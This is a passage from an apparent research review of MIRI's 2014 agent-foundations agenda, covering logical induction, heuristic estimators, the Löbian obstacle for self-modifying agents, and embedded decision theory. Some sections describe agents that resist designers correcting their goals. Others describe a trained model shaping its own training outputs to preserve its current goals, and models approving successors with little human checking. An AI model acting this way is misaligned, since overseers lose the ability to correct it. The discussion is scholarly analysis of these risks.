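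Defining such a market does not show that a program can run one. The program has to set prices before it knows what traders will do, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. This circularity is a problem for some sentences, such as one that states "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents the sentence is true and worth $1, so traders buy it. At 60 cents it is false and worthless, so they sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would buy or sell at every price. The smoothness condition prevents this by requiring orders to change gradually, so that a trader moving from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

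The algorithm uses this to find safe prices. It tries out an adjustment in which each price moves up by the number of shares the trader would buy, or down by the number it would sell, without leaving the range from 0 to 1:

adjusted price = max(0, min(1, price + shares ordered at that price))

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a smooth enough adjustment of this kind always leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. For example, if a trader buys below 60 cents, sells above it, and orders less as the price approaches it, the adjustment leaves a price of exactly 60 cents unchanged because the trader does nothing there. If the trader would buy at any price, the unchanged price is $1, and nobody can profit from buying a share at $1. The program usually can't find such prices exactly, so it searches through lists of prices until it finds one that limits the trader's gain on day *n* to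 at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. The trader's total gain over all days can therefore never exceed a dollar.

That handles only one trader, and there are infinitely many. The algorithm works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding one more each day. It gives copies of each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could exceed its budget. It then adds all the orders together, with smaller and smaller weights for traders further down the list, and treats the total as one order from a "supertrader". If any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the supertrader. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader can't gain more than a dollar in total, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

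### A distant digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits of pi too far out for any efficient program to compute in time, and ask on day *n* whether the *n*th of these digits is a 7. Each question is easy to write down and has a definite answer, which the deductive process will eventually reach.

If the market keeps pricing these sentences at 15 cents, a trader can profit by selling a share in each. Once 1,000 of them have been settled, the trader has taken in $150 and owes about $100, because about a tenth of the digits are 7s and each of those shares pays $1. The trader has to limit how fast it sells, because the unsettled digits could all turn out to be 7s, leaving it owing more than it can afford. With that precaution, its profits can grow without limit. If the price stayed at 5 cents, the trader could profit in the same way by buying. This kind of trade stops being profitable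 only when the price is near 10 cents.

Under the theorem, if a sequence of sentences is true with some fixed frequency and looks random to efficient traders, the prices approach that frequency. Applying this to pi requires the unproven assumption that there is no quick way to predict the chosen digits. The price of a sentence giving a digit's value then stays near 10 cents until the digit is computed, when it moves to $1 or $0. The prices for "is a 0" through "is a 9" also come to add up to $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling the whole set.

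The theorem shows that errors tend to zero along the sequence but not how soon, so it guarantees nothing about any one digit on any one day.

### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties, some of them decades old, that people had wanted a good reasoner about logic to have. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, then proved that ten more follow.

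*Convergence* means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. *Coherence in the limit* means that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and if two sentences exclude one another, the price of the claim that one or the other is true is the sum of their prices.

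These two properties alone are not very impressive. Demski had published an algorithm with coherent limits in 2012. Even a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof, and then switches to 1, gets all the theorems right in the end. The stronger result is *timely learning*. If a quick program can write out a series of theorems, one a day, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

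*Calibration* means that among sentences given a probability near 80 per cent, about 80 per cent turn out true, provided that proportion settles down, which it sometimes doesn't. Suppose one unpredictable digit decides whether a single sentence is true, another decides ten sentences, another a hundred, and so on. A probability of 50 per cent is right for each sentence, but the record will look badly calibrated after one digit makes a million sentences true.

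The property closest to MIRI's other concerns is *self-trust*. Roughly,

E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*

If a logical inductor learns that it will later give a sentence φ a probability above *p*, it should already give φ a probability of at least *p*, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. For example, if it learns that it will be more than 95 per cent sure of a claim, it should already be about that sure, even if the claim looks unlikely now. Löb's theorem makes this kind of trust difficult with formal proof, an obstacle that belongs with the problem of agents that build successors. Probabilities make such trust easier, and they also make paradoxes easier to handle. Given a series of sentences that each state "my price on day *n* is below 80 cents", where the price represents the inductor's probability for that sentence, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader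 can tell which side it will fall on.

### What it cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues called their result a "partial solution" and their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm searches for prices by brute force. It also works on every question without prioritizing any, whereas an agent with an hour to make a decision would want to spend it on the few that matter.

The lack of guarantees at any finite time is a serious weakness. The paper proves that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are ruined on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The theorem would still apply if the prices were ruined on every day that a real computer will ever run. The specific algorithm does not behave this way, but the criterion alone gives no reason to trust any prices that anyone will see.

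"Logical Induction" also had to give something up because of Sawin and Demski's theorem, and Garrabrant and colleagues gave up certainty about generalisations. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but could not be proved from the axioms, its price would stay below $1 however many even numbers passed the test.

### How much of the 2014 problem this solved

The agenda's goal was idealised solutions, like Shannon's for chess, so the impracticality of logical induction is no objection. Logical induction handles impossible possibilities as Soares and Fallenstein asked. Its final prices are a probability distribution over complete theories, and its daily prices are a computable approximation that accounts for every assignment of truth values the published theorems have not ruled out.

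It is harder to judge whether the problem of logical priors was solved, because the agenda called for "satisfactory" priors without defining the term. The final prices leave some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including standard set theory, and the algorithm approximates them. The algorithm lacks only one of the properties that people wanted from a prior in the limit, and Sawin and Demski had shown that no computable method could have them all. It would be unreasonable to call the problem unsolved because of that one missing property.

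A recent philosophy paper is less encouraging. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic is consistent with everything provable. The best available are probabilities that a program approaches in the limit, with no way to tell how close it has come. They consider this useless for finite beings. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about the limit, but know how fast their estimates improve.

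Mercier and colleagues' theorem is compatible with logical induction, whose daily prices are computable because they are not yet consistent with everything provable. The researchers end by writing that they are "still unsure" how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Logical induction is a ten-year-old candidate that they don't cite. But their complaint about limits fully applies to it, because timely learning guarantees that an inductor will get ahead of the theorem-prover without guaranteeing when.

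Work on logical uncertainty as a separate problem declined after 2016, and the shortcomings that Garrabrant and colleagues listed suggest a reason. Most of them belonged to other research problems. Choosing what to think about is part of decision-making, and the agenda had already placed under decision theory the question of what would have followed if a deterministic program had given a different output. The remaining shortcoming was speed. Soares and Fallenstein had restricted their agenda to tools specifically for aligning AI, as opposed to tools for making it more intelligent, and a fast general method of guessing at unproved facts would make AI more intelligent. On this reading, researchers stopped because they had finished the part they set out to do and had reasons not to work on speed, not because they were stuck.

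### Heuristic arguments

One California nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later took up the question again from a different direction. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had proposed his own logical prior in 2014. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians estimate things they can't prove.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. Around 10,000, roughly one number in nine is prime. If *x* being prime and *x* + 2 being prime were unrelated, both would be prime for about one *x* in 85, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009, but chance could account for the difference. For numbers up to *N*, the estimate is *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs. This grows without limit, so by this argument there should be infinitely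 many twin primes, which nobody had proved when they wrote.

Every step is strict deduction except the assumption that the two events are unrelated. Christiano and colleagues call this the *presumption of independence*: when no connection between X and Y is known, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages. This can go badly wrong, since the same argument predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one unless it takes into account that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. For twin primes, all known connections together raise the estimate by about 30 per cent.

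"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) calls for a *heuristic estimator*, a program that would reason systematically under logical uncertainty. It would take a claim and any number of arguments, and return a best guess that further arguments could change. A proof checker, by comparison, only accepts or rejects a supposed proof of a claim. The paper lists six properties the estimator should have. Constants should keep their value, and the estimate for a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Proofs should count as arguments. Irrelevant arguments should not affect the estimate, nor should repeating or reordering arguments. Quantities with no known connection should be treated as independent.

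In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all these demands, modest as they look. They show how an obvious candidate fails. It guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nothing else is known about them. Exactly one of the four combinations must hold, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The candidate gives each combination a probability of one half, for a total of 2. A good estimator would give each a quarter.

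The paper also leaves out a seventh property that one might expect, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. It suggests that no estimator could have this property, because a valid argument can point out only one of two effects that cancel, which makes the estimate worse until somebody points out the other.

A logical inductor learns from its record which patterns to trust, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to base its estimates on arguments. This difference matters for AI because a trained network is also a precisely defined computation about which people can prove very little. Christiano and colleagues discuss possible uses in machine learning in an appendix. Ideally, researchers could use a network's structure to estimate how often it will do something disastrous, instead of relying on a test in which the disaster happened not to occur.

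*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continued the search and added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates will be too low, it should already have raised them. Logical inductors have a similar property over time, since their current estimate approaches the estimate they expect to make later. The 2024 paper found little earlier work on formalising such estimates outside its own line of research, apart from a 2012 discussion by the mathematician Terence Tao. So research on the question continues, but few people work on it.

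### Did trained models make the theory unnecessary?

One could argue that deep learning made the problem moot. A language model asked for a distant digit of pi assigns a probability to each possible answer, although nobody programmed it with a theory of impossible possibilities. Engineers got models to make guesses about mathematics by training them on examples.

This shows that designers can build a machine that reasons under logical uncertainty without first understanding such reasoning. The agenda never quite assumed otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that it might be possible to build generally intelligent systems before anyone understood reliable reasoning, and gave this as a reason for starting early. They wanted to know why one should trust a machine's judgement about things it has not worked out, a question that is harder to answer when nobody designed the machine in detail.

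A natural way to test a model's reasoning under logical uncertainty is to measure its calibration on mathematical questions with known answers, by grouping its replies by confidence and checking how often it was right at each level. Good calibration would be useful, but the theory of logical induction shows why it would be weak evidence of good reasoning. Suppose a model assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred claims. Fifty are true, and the model has every reason to be certain of them. Of the other fifty, 60 per cent are true. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 80 of the hundred claims are true, but it should have been certain of the first fifty and 60 per cent confident in each of the rest.

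Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved a stronger property than calibration. On sequences where the frequency of true claims converges, no efficient method can pick out a subset of claims on which a logical inductor is consistently too confident or too cautious. One could test language models against the same standard by training a second program to bet against them and seeing whether it makes money. This test would cover only questions that somebody can eventually settle, but the worrying cases are those where people need the model's opinion because they can't check it.

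The formal problem of 2014 was solved within two years in the idealised form in which it was posed, so neither "dissolved" nor "stalled" describes it. The remaining practical problem of getting trustworthy estimates about a particular computation from a limited amount of thought has been partly absorbed into the work on heuristic arguments. A good heuristic estimator would supply much of what logical induction lacks, though somebody would still have to find the arguments it needs.

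## Agents that modify themselves or build successors

In 2014 MIRI thought people would probably build a generally intelligent system that would improve itself or design something smarter, rather than build a superintelligent system directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system judged its successor. Soares and Fallenstein compared a military drone with an artificial general running an entire war. Engineers could use existing tools to verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but they could not check the general's strategies one by one, because it would come up with strategies nobody expected.

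A system that builds a successor smarter than itself can't work out what the successor would do in every situation. If it could, the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* (2016) uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers ran it against Garry Kasparov without knowing which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible games. This gave them good reason to believe that its search was aimed at winning and was effective. MIRI used the term *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, for the idea that an agent has to judge a smarter agent by its design, without predicting each of its actions.

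MIRI's researchers used formal proof as their model of such judgement. A proof that two even numbers always have an even sum covers every pair without anyone having to check each one. Similarly, a parent agent would like to prove that all its successor's actions will be safe without knowing what each one will be. In January 2015, MIRI conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. It studied proof-based agents because it knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning, and it hoped that the results would carry over to more realistic ones.

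### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) described a simple agent of this kind. The agent has a default plan, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an alternative and supplies a proof that it is at least as good as the default. A verifier checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent acts on the proposal. Otherwise, the agent follows the default.

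A person who believes the theorems of the agent's logical theory can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default plan. But if the suggester proposes building a new agent of the same design, the parent must prove the same thing about the new agent, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents it from doing so.

Call the theory T, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ" and □φ for the statement, inside the theory, that T proves φ. For any theory that includes basic arithmetic, Löb's theorem says:

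If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", T can already prove φ. This is surprising because the premise seems harmless. The result follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged theory can then prove that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since the assumption that φ is false contradicts T, T proves φ.

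Now let a parent that reasons in T consider a successor that acts only on proofs in T.

1. The parent reads the successor's code and establishes that if the successor takes an action *a*, then T proves that *a* is safe.
2. The parent doesn't know which actions the successor will take. To conclude that they will be safe, it needs T to prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*) for every action *a*.
3. By Löb's theorem, T then proves Safe(*a*) for every action *a*.

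A theory that lets the parent approve the successor can therefore also be used to prove that every possible action is safe, including draining the coolant from a nuclear reactor. Standard set theory presumably does not prove such things, so it cannot supply step 2, and a parent using it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. MIRI called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

Giving the agent more trust in its own reasoning can create a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares illustrated with the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants to press a button eventually but doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every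 later moment and never presses the button. An agent limited to standard set theory can't complete this argument, so it presses the button now. The Löbian obstacle thus prevents the paradox, and a good solution would have to remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

Russell and colleagues shared MIRI's concern. In their 2015 long-term priorities, they included the verification of systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves" and cited the difficulty with Gödel's theorem. They did not know whether anyone could overcome it, or whether other equally strong verification methods would face a similar problem.

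### What the partial solutions cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the problem in a 2013 paper on *tiling agents*, whose design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. In the simplest solution they described, each parent uses a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. A parent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but it can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only raise the limit to a thousand rewrites.

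Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of theories in which each trusts the next one up, so that the rewriting never has to stop. This trust extends only to statements that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check it for any given moment. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*", for all *t*, has this form, but "The agent will press the button eventually" does not, so an agent with only this kind of trust can't use it to justify putting off pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares showed how to state an agent's expected utility in the required form, provided that the agent discounts later rewards and all the quantities are computable. Soares's companion report, *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), extended their main result to environments with a particular causal structure.

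After a summer workshop at MIRI, a participant posted a summary, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*. Two constructions already dealt with both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but the participants found neither satisfactory, and the post was an attempt to explain why. Agents that relied on a chain of theories could trust a slightly altered successor but not an exact copy, so they would want to rewrite themselves every time they examined their own code. Agents built on the other construction could trust copies of themselves about future decisions but not about the present one, so an agent that saw an identical agent solve the problem it was facing could not simply copy the answer.

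Most of these agents could not even rely on their own notes. If an agent proved a difficult result, wrote it down and read the note a week later, it could infer that it once had a proof. But by Löb's theorem, it could not in general infer that the result was true, so it would have to prove it again.

*Reflective oracles* avoid the paradoxes of self-reference by using randomness. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above *p*, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher, answers no if it is lower, and may answer at random if it is exactly *p*. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes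 and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the probability of outputting 1 exactly one half.

An agent can choose between two actions by asking the oracle one question. It describes a coin that lands heads more than half the time if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and less than half the time if action 0 does, then asks whether the probability of heads is above one half. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents can reason about each other without infinite regress, and that they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its strategy alone. Researchers still use the idea in game theory, for instance in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). It helps less with the problem of successors, because no real program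 can implement the oracle, and because the oracle lets an agent learn how another will behave, whereas the original problem was what an agent should do when it can't learn this.

### When an agent would change its own goals

A self-modifying agent might also change what it wants. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, gave the example of an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

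| Agent | Which goals it uses to judge the future | Whether it expects modification to change its later actions | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | Types the command |
| Ignorant | The goals it has now | No | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The goals it has now | Yes | Leaves its goals alone |

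The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after typing the command, which is bad by its present standards. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it switches to in the course of events that actually occurs will also be optimal by its original goals. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. It would resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly written goal, and might stop itself from learning or exploring if either reduced the utility it expected.

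The Löbian obstacle remains despite this result. Everitt and colleagues assumed an ideal agent that can calculate the expected value of every possible modification, but under the Vingean principle an agent cannot do this for a successor smarter than itself. They also assumed that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and called relaxing this assumption an important next step.

### How the formal work wound down

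In June 2016, Yudkowsky still called tiling agents "presently the main line of research trying to slowly get started" on the problem in his LessWrong entry. MIRI's agenda, published a month later, left it out. Logical induction then gave agents a probabilistic kind of trust in their own later beliefs, but not in a successor of a different design. Demski and Garrabrant kept the topic only as part of robust delegation, a larger topic in their work on embedded agency. Some interest remained outside MIRI when Creighton (2019) interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*.

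Nobody seems to have announced that the work was over or explained why. The best clue is the workshop summary, which noted that the existing solutions passed both test problems and that people's dissatisfaction with them was "insufficiently articulated". Progress is hard when researchers can't say what is wrong with the latest solution. The summary suggested harder tests and called for combining the logic with probability and decision theory, which would have been a much larger project. One commenter said the discussion seemed dead.

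Another possible reason is that the obstacle matters only if the agent is allowed to rewrite everything, including the part that approves rewrites. A commenter on an Alignment Forum post seeking collaborators on tiling research asked whether tiling was worth the extra difficulty. They were more interested in designs with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm never changes but the system it trains can become very powerful.

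Demski, Hsia and Rapoport resumed the work on a small scale in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They started from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and looked for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility does not want to modify itself. An agent that chooses its whole plan for every situation in a single calculation never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. They found this result unsatisfying because such an agent has no later decisions to trust, and no realistic agent could plan everything in advance. For an agent that decides one step at a time, they first had to assume that its separate decisions never undermine its best overall plan. They called this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then looked for weaker ones.

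One of the replacements required the agent to know what its best future choice would be. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows some error in that knowledge. The error carries over in full to the conclusion, so the agent has to learn to predict its future choices more and more accurately before the theorem provides much reassurance. Demski and colleagues wrote that tiling theorems still have "a long way to go" before they can yield significant practical advice.

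### Self-improvement without proofs

Meanwhile, other researchers built systems that rewrite themselves. An older theoretical design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, may change any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Fallenstein and Soares had pointed out that the Löbian obstacle applies to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 does not require such proofs. It generates modified versions of its own code, tests how well they perform, and uses the results to select which versions to modify further.

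Here the agent is built on a language model, and only the code around the model changes. According to the 2026 paper that introduced "hyperagents", this approach suits programming because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming can also get better at improving itself. In other fields, better performance does not generally make an agent better at self-improvement. The hyperagents could therefore also change the procedure that produces new versions. They added features such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance, and these improvements carried over from one field to another.

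None of these programs has to verify that its successor is trustworthy. Selecting agents by test score can still go wrong, because agents that score well do not reliably produce the best descendants.

AI systems also help build their successors by doing research at the companies that train them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

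Many copies of a model do parts of the work on the next model, alongside people who decide what to train and whether to release it. This is self-improvement in a looser sense than MIRI had in mind, which was a single agent inspecting its own code and deciding what to become. The less people check for themselves, the closer the process comes to a model approving its own successor.

A model can also influence its successor through its own training, which strengthens or weakens the behaviour it shows. A model that understood this could choose its outputs in training so that later versions would keep its current goals. This might be harmless if its developers wanted those goals, but a model with bad goals could preserve them in the same way.

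### Which parts of the theory apply to trained successors

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about agents that rely on the same theory. It does not show that an AI system cannot build a successor, or that the successor will be dangerous if it does. The limit does not affect a company that trains a model and tests it, or the Darwin Gödel Machine, because neither relies on such a proof.

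For trained models, the argument fails before it reaches the Löbian obstacle. Its first step was easy in the original derivation because the parent could read in the successor's code that it would act only on proofs of safety. Nobody can read anything like that in the weights of a neural network. MIRI's researchers could take this step for granted while they tried to complete the argument, but it is the hard part for current systems. Even a perfect solution to the Löbian obstacle would not show whether a trained model's successor will have the same goals as the model.

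The Vingean principle still applies, since it never depended on logic. Testing shows how a new model behaves in only a sample of situations, and the situations that matter most may be those in which it finds an option its testers missed. Small risks also add up over many generations. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving a system's good behaviour, the chance that the behaviour survives 1,000 rewrites is only about 37 per cent. MIRI therefore wanted something close to proof for each step, and test results rarely justify that much confidence.

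The procrastination paradox also has a plausible counterpart. It would be a company that leaves the hardest safety questions for its next model, because that model will be better at research, and then does the same with the model after that. Fallenstein and Soares noted that the informal argument depends only on the agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning, not on how the agent works. No theorem shows that the company's approach must go wrong, and the next model may well answer the questions. But a commenter on the workshop summary stated a sensible rule for such cases, that for every decision some particular version of the agent should have done the checking "rather than passing the buck".

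Everitt and colleagues' results are harder to apply to language models. In their framework, ordinary learning is not self-modification, since an agent that adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards is still following a single fixed rule for doing so. Their agents choose their next version directly, whereas a language model in training chooses only its outputs and an outside algorithm changes its weights. A model that chose its outputs based on how training would change it would resemble the realistic agent, which judges its future self by its present goals. But the theorem assumes a perfect planner with an explicit utility function. It explains why a capable planner would protect its goals, but not how often a trained model will try to or whether it will succeed.

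Proofs may also return to research on self-modifying programs. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in language models and verification makes it worth reconsidering programs that inspect and modify themselves, provided each modification comes with a proof. This is close to the suggester and verifier of 2014. The system avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as its proof checker never changes, because it never has to approve a new one. The guarantee would cover properties that can be stated formally, such as never writing to certain files, but "safe" in the sense of the old derivation can't yet be stated formally.

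### Dissolved or stalled

The problem arguably "dissolved" because it assumed agents that approve their successors by formal proof, and nobody built any. This is true of the Löbian obstacle taken literally, which has no practical bearing on how companies now produce new models. The mathematical problem was partly solved, since constructions that passed the original tests existed by the time of the workshop.

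But the obstacle was only one of the two technical problems that Soares and Fallenstein listed under this topic. The other was how agents can reliably reason about agents smarter than themselves without predicting each action. That question arises whenever AI systems help build more capable ones, as they now do. MIRI said in 2015 that proofs were a stand-in for more realistic reasoning, so the question still applies even though current systems don't use proofs.

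This broader problem is better described as stalled. Several people made serious attempts between 2013 and 2016, judged the results unsatisfactory and moved on. None of them clearly said they had given up, and some may have found logical uncertainty more promising. Demski and colleagues returned to the subject in 2025, which suggests that it was not a dead end. They pointed out that the same theory could cover a person deciding whether to trust an AI. Much of that version of the question is now part of scalable oversight, where far more researchers work on it. Those researchers concentrate on how people can supervise a more capable system, though, so an answer would settle the older question only as long as people, rather than the previous model, do the supervising.

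## Decision theory and agents that are part of their world

Most theories of rational choice describe an agent that is separate from the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant call this agent Alexei and picture him playing a video game. He watches the screen and presses buttons, and never has to consider whether he is part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, is a robot made of the same material as her surroundings and much smaller than they are. Every real AI system is in Emmy's position. One part of the 2014 agenda dealt with how such an agent can learn about its world, and another with how it can make decisions.

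### The ideal agent outside its world

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way for an agent to learn about a world it is not part of. The agent receives a series of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next one. It considers every computer program that could be producing the series, discards those that don't match the data so far, and takes a weighted vote of the rest. A program ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. If a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both fit the data but give different predictions for the next bit, the shorter one has eight times the weight.

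Marcus Hutter extended *Solomonoff induction* to an agent that acts, which he called *AIXI*. In each round AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It values an action *a* roughly as follows:

value(a) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × R(q, a), summed over all programs q that fit the history so far

Here R(q, a) is the total reward AIXI would collect if program q were its environment and it took action *a* now, then followed its best plan.

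No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to go through infinitely many programs, but that doesn't disqualify it as an ideal. The difficulty is that AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. Its hypotheses include a world in which no reward ever follows pulling a certain cable, but not one in which pulling the cable stops AIXI from choosing.

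*Naturalized induction* was the problem of finding an equivalent of Solomonoff's theory for an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal statement of what such an agent has to learn, which environments contain it, what makes one of those environments simpler than another, and how to score the agent. Solomonoff had answered these questions for an agent outside its environment. Any program could be the environment, shorter programs were more likely, and the agent was scored on how well it predicted the next bit.

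An obvious repair is to have AIXI treat its own actions as more data to predict. Researchers had mostly assumed that this fails, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined that assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In their simplest environment, the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and gets the same number back as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this simple rule. But the proof uses sequences chosen by a hypothetical adversary, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. With a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the agent does learn any computable environment without randomness.

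A better repair uses reflective oracles, which let agents reason about one another without infinite regress. An AIXI with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents with the same oracle. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but seriously limited, because the agent still has unlimited computing power. Emmy has limited computing power and is too small to hold even one complete description of her world, so her hypotheses never include the true one.

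Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, in development since 2020, starts from this last difficulty. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open, for example "the reward always matches the action, and anything else may happen". Formally, it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. If one policy would earn 10 or 2 depending on the part left open, and another would earn 6 or 5, it picks the second. Kosoy presented a 2021 extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, as a formal theory of naturalized induction. Its agents need not know everything, but they are pessimistic by design, which not everyone would call rational.

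### What "if I acted otherwise" means for a program

An agent has to compare what would happen under each action to find the best one. This comparison is odd for a deterministic program, which has only one possible output in a given situation. Any statement about what would follow from a different output describes something the program's code rules out. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of *logical counterfactuals* to explain what else changes when we suppose that a program returns something it doesn't.

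Their standard example was a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give the agent these payoffs:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory* (CDT), the most widely accepted theory among philosophers, evaluates an action by its physical effects and holds everything else fixed. The agent can't affect its copy, so CDT treats the probability *p* that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. By this calculation defecting is one point better whatever *p* is, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2. The calculation is wrong because it includes impossible cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects.

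Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player is not an exact copy of the agent, which answers the common objection that nobody meets an exact copy of themselves. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above three quarters. At 90 per cent, the values are 1.8 and 1.2. This calculation assumes that the agent may treat its own choice as information about the other player's, which defenders of CDT deny.

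*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) allows that. An EDT agent takes the action that it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, so it cooperates with its copy. But it can also pay for good news that its payment does not cause. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an agent owns shares in a company and believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the agent will do. She sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives it reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, so it pays. Agents that pay get the letter 99.6 per cent of the time and lose $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for agents that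 refuse.

EDT has a more basic problem with agents that know their own code. If the agent is certain it won't take an action, the action has probability zero, and calculating what to expect given that action means dividing zero by zero.

### Taking five dollars over ten

Using logic to avoid these troubles can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent can go wrong if it looks for proofs about what each action leads to and takes the one with the better result. They use the *five-and-ten problem*, where an agent that cares only about money has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

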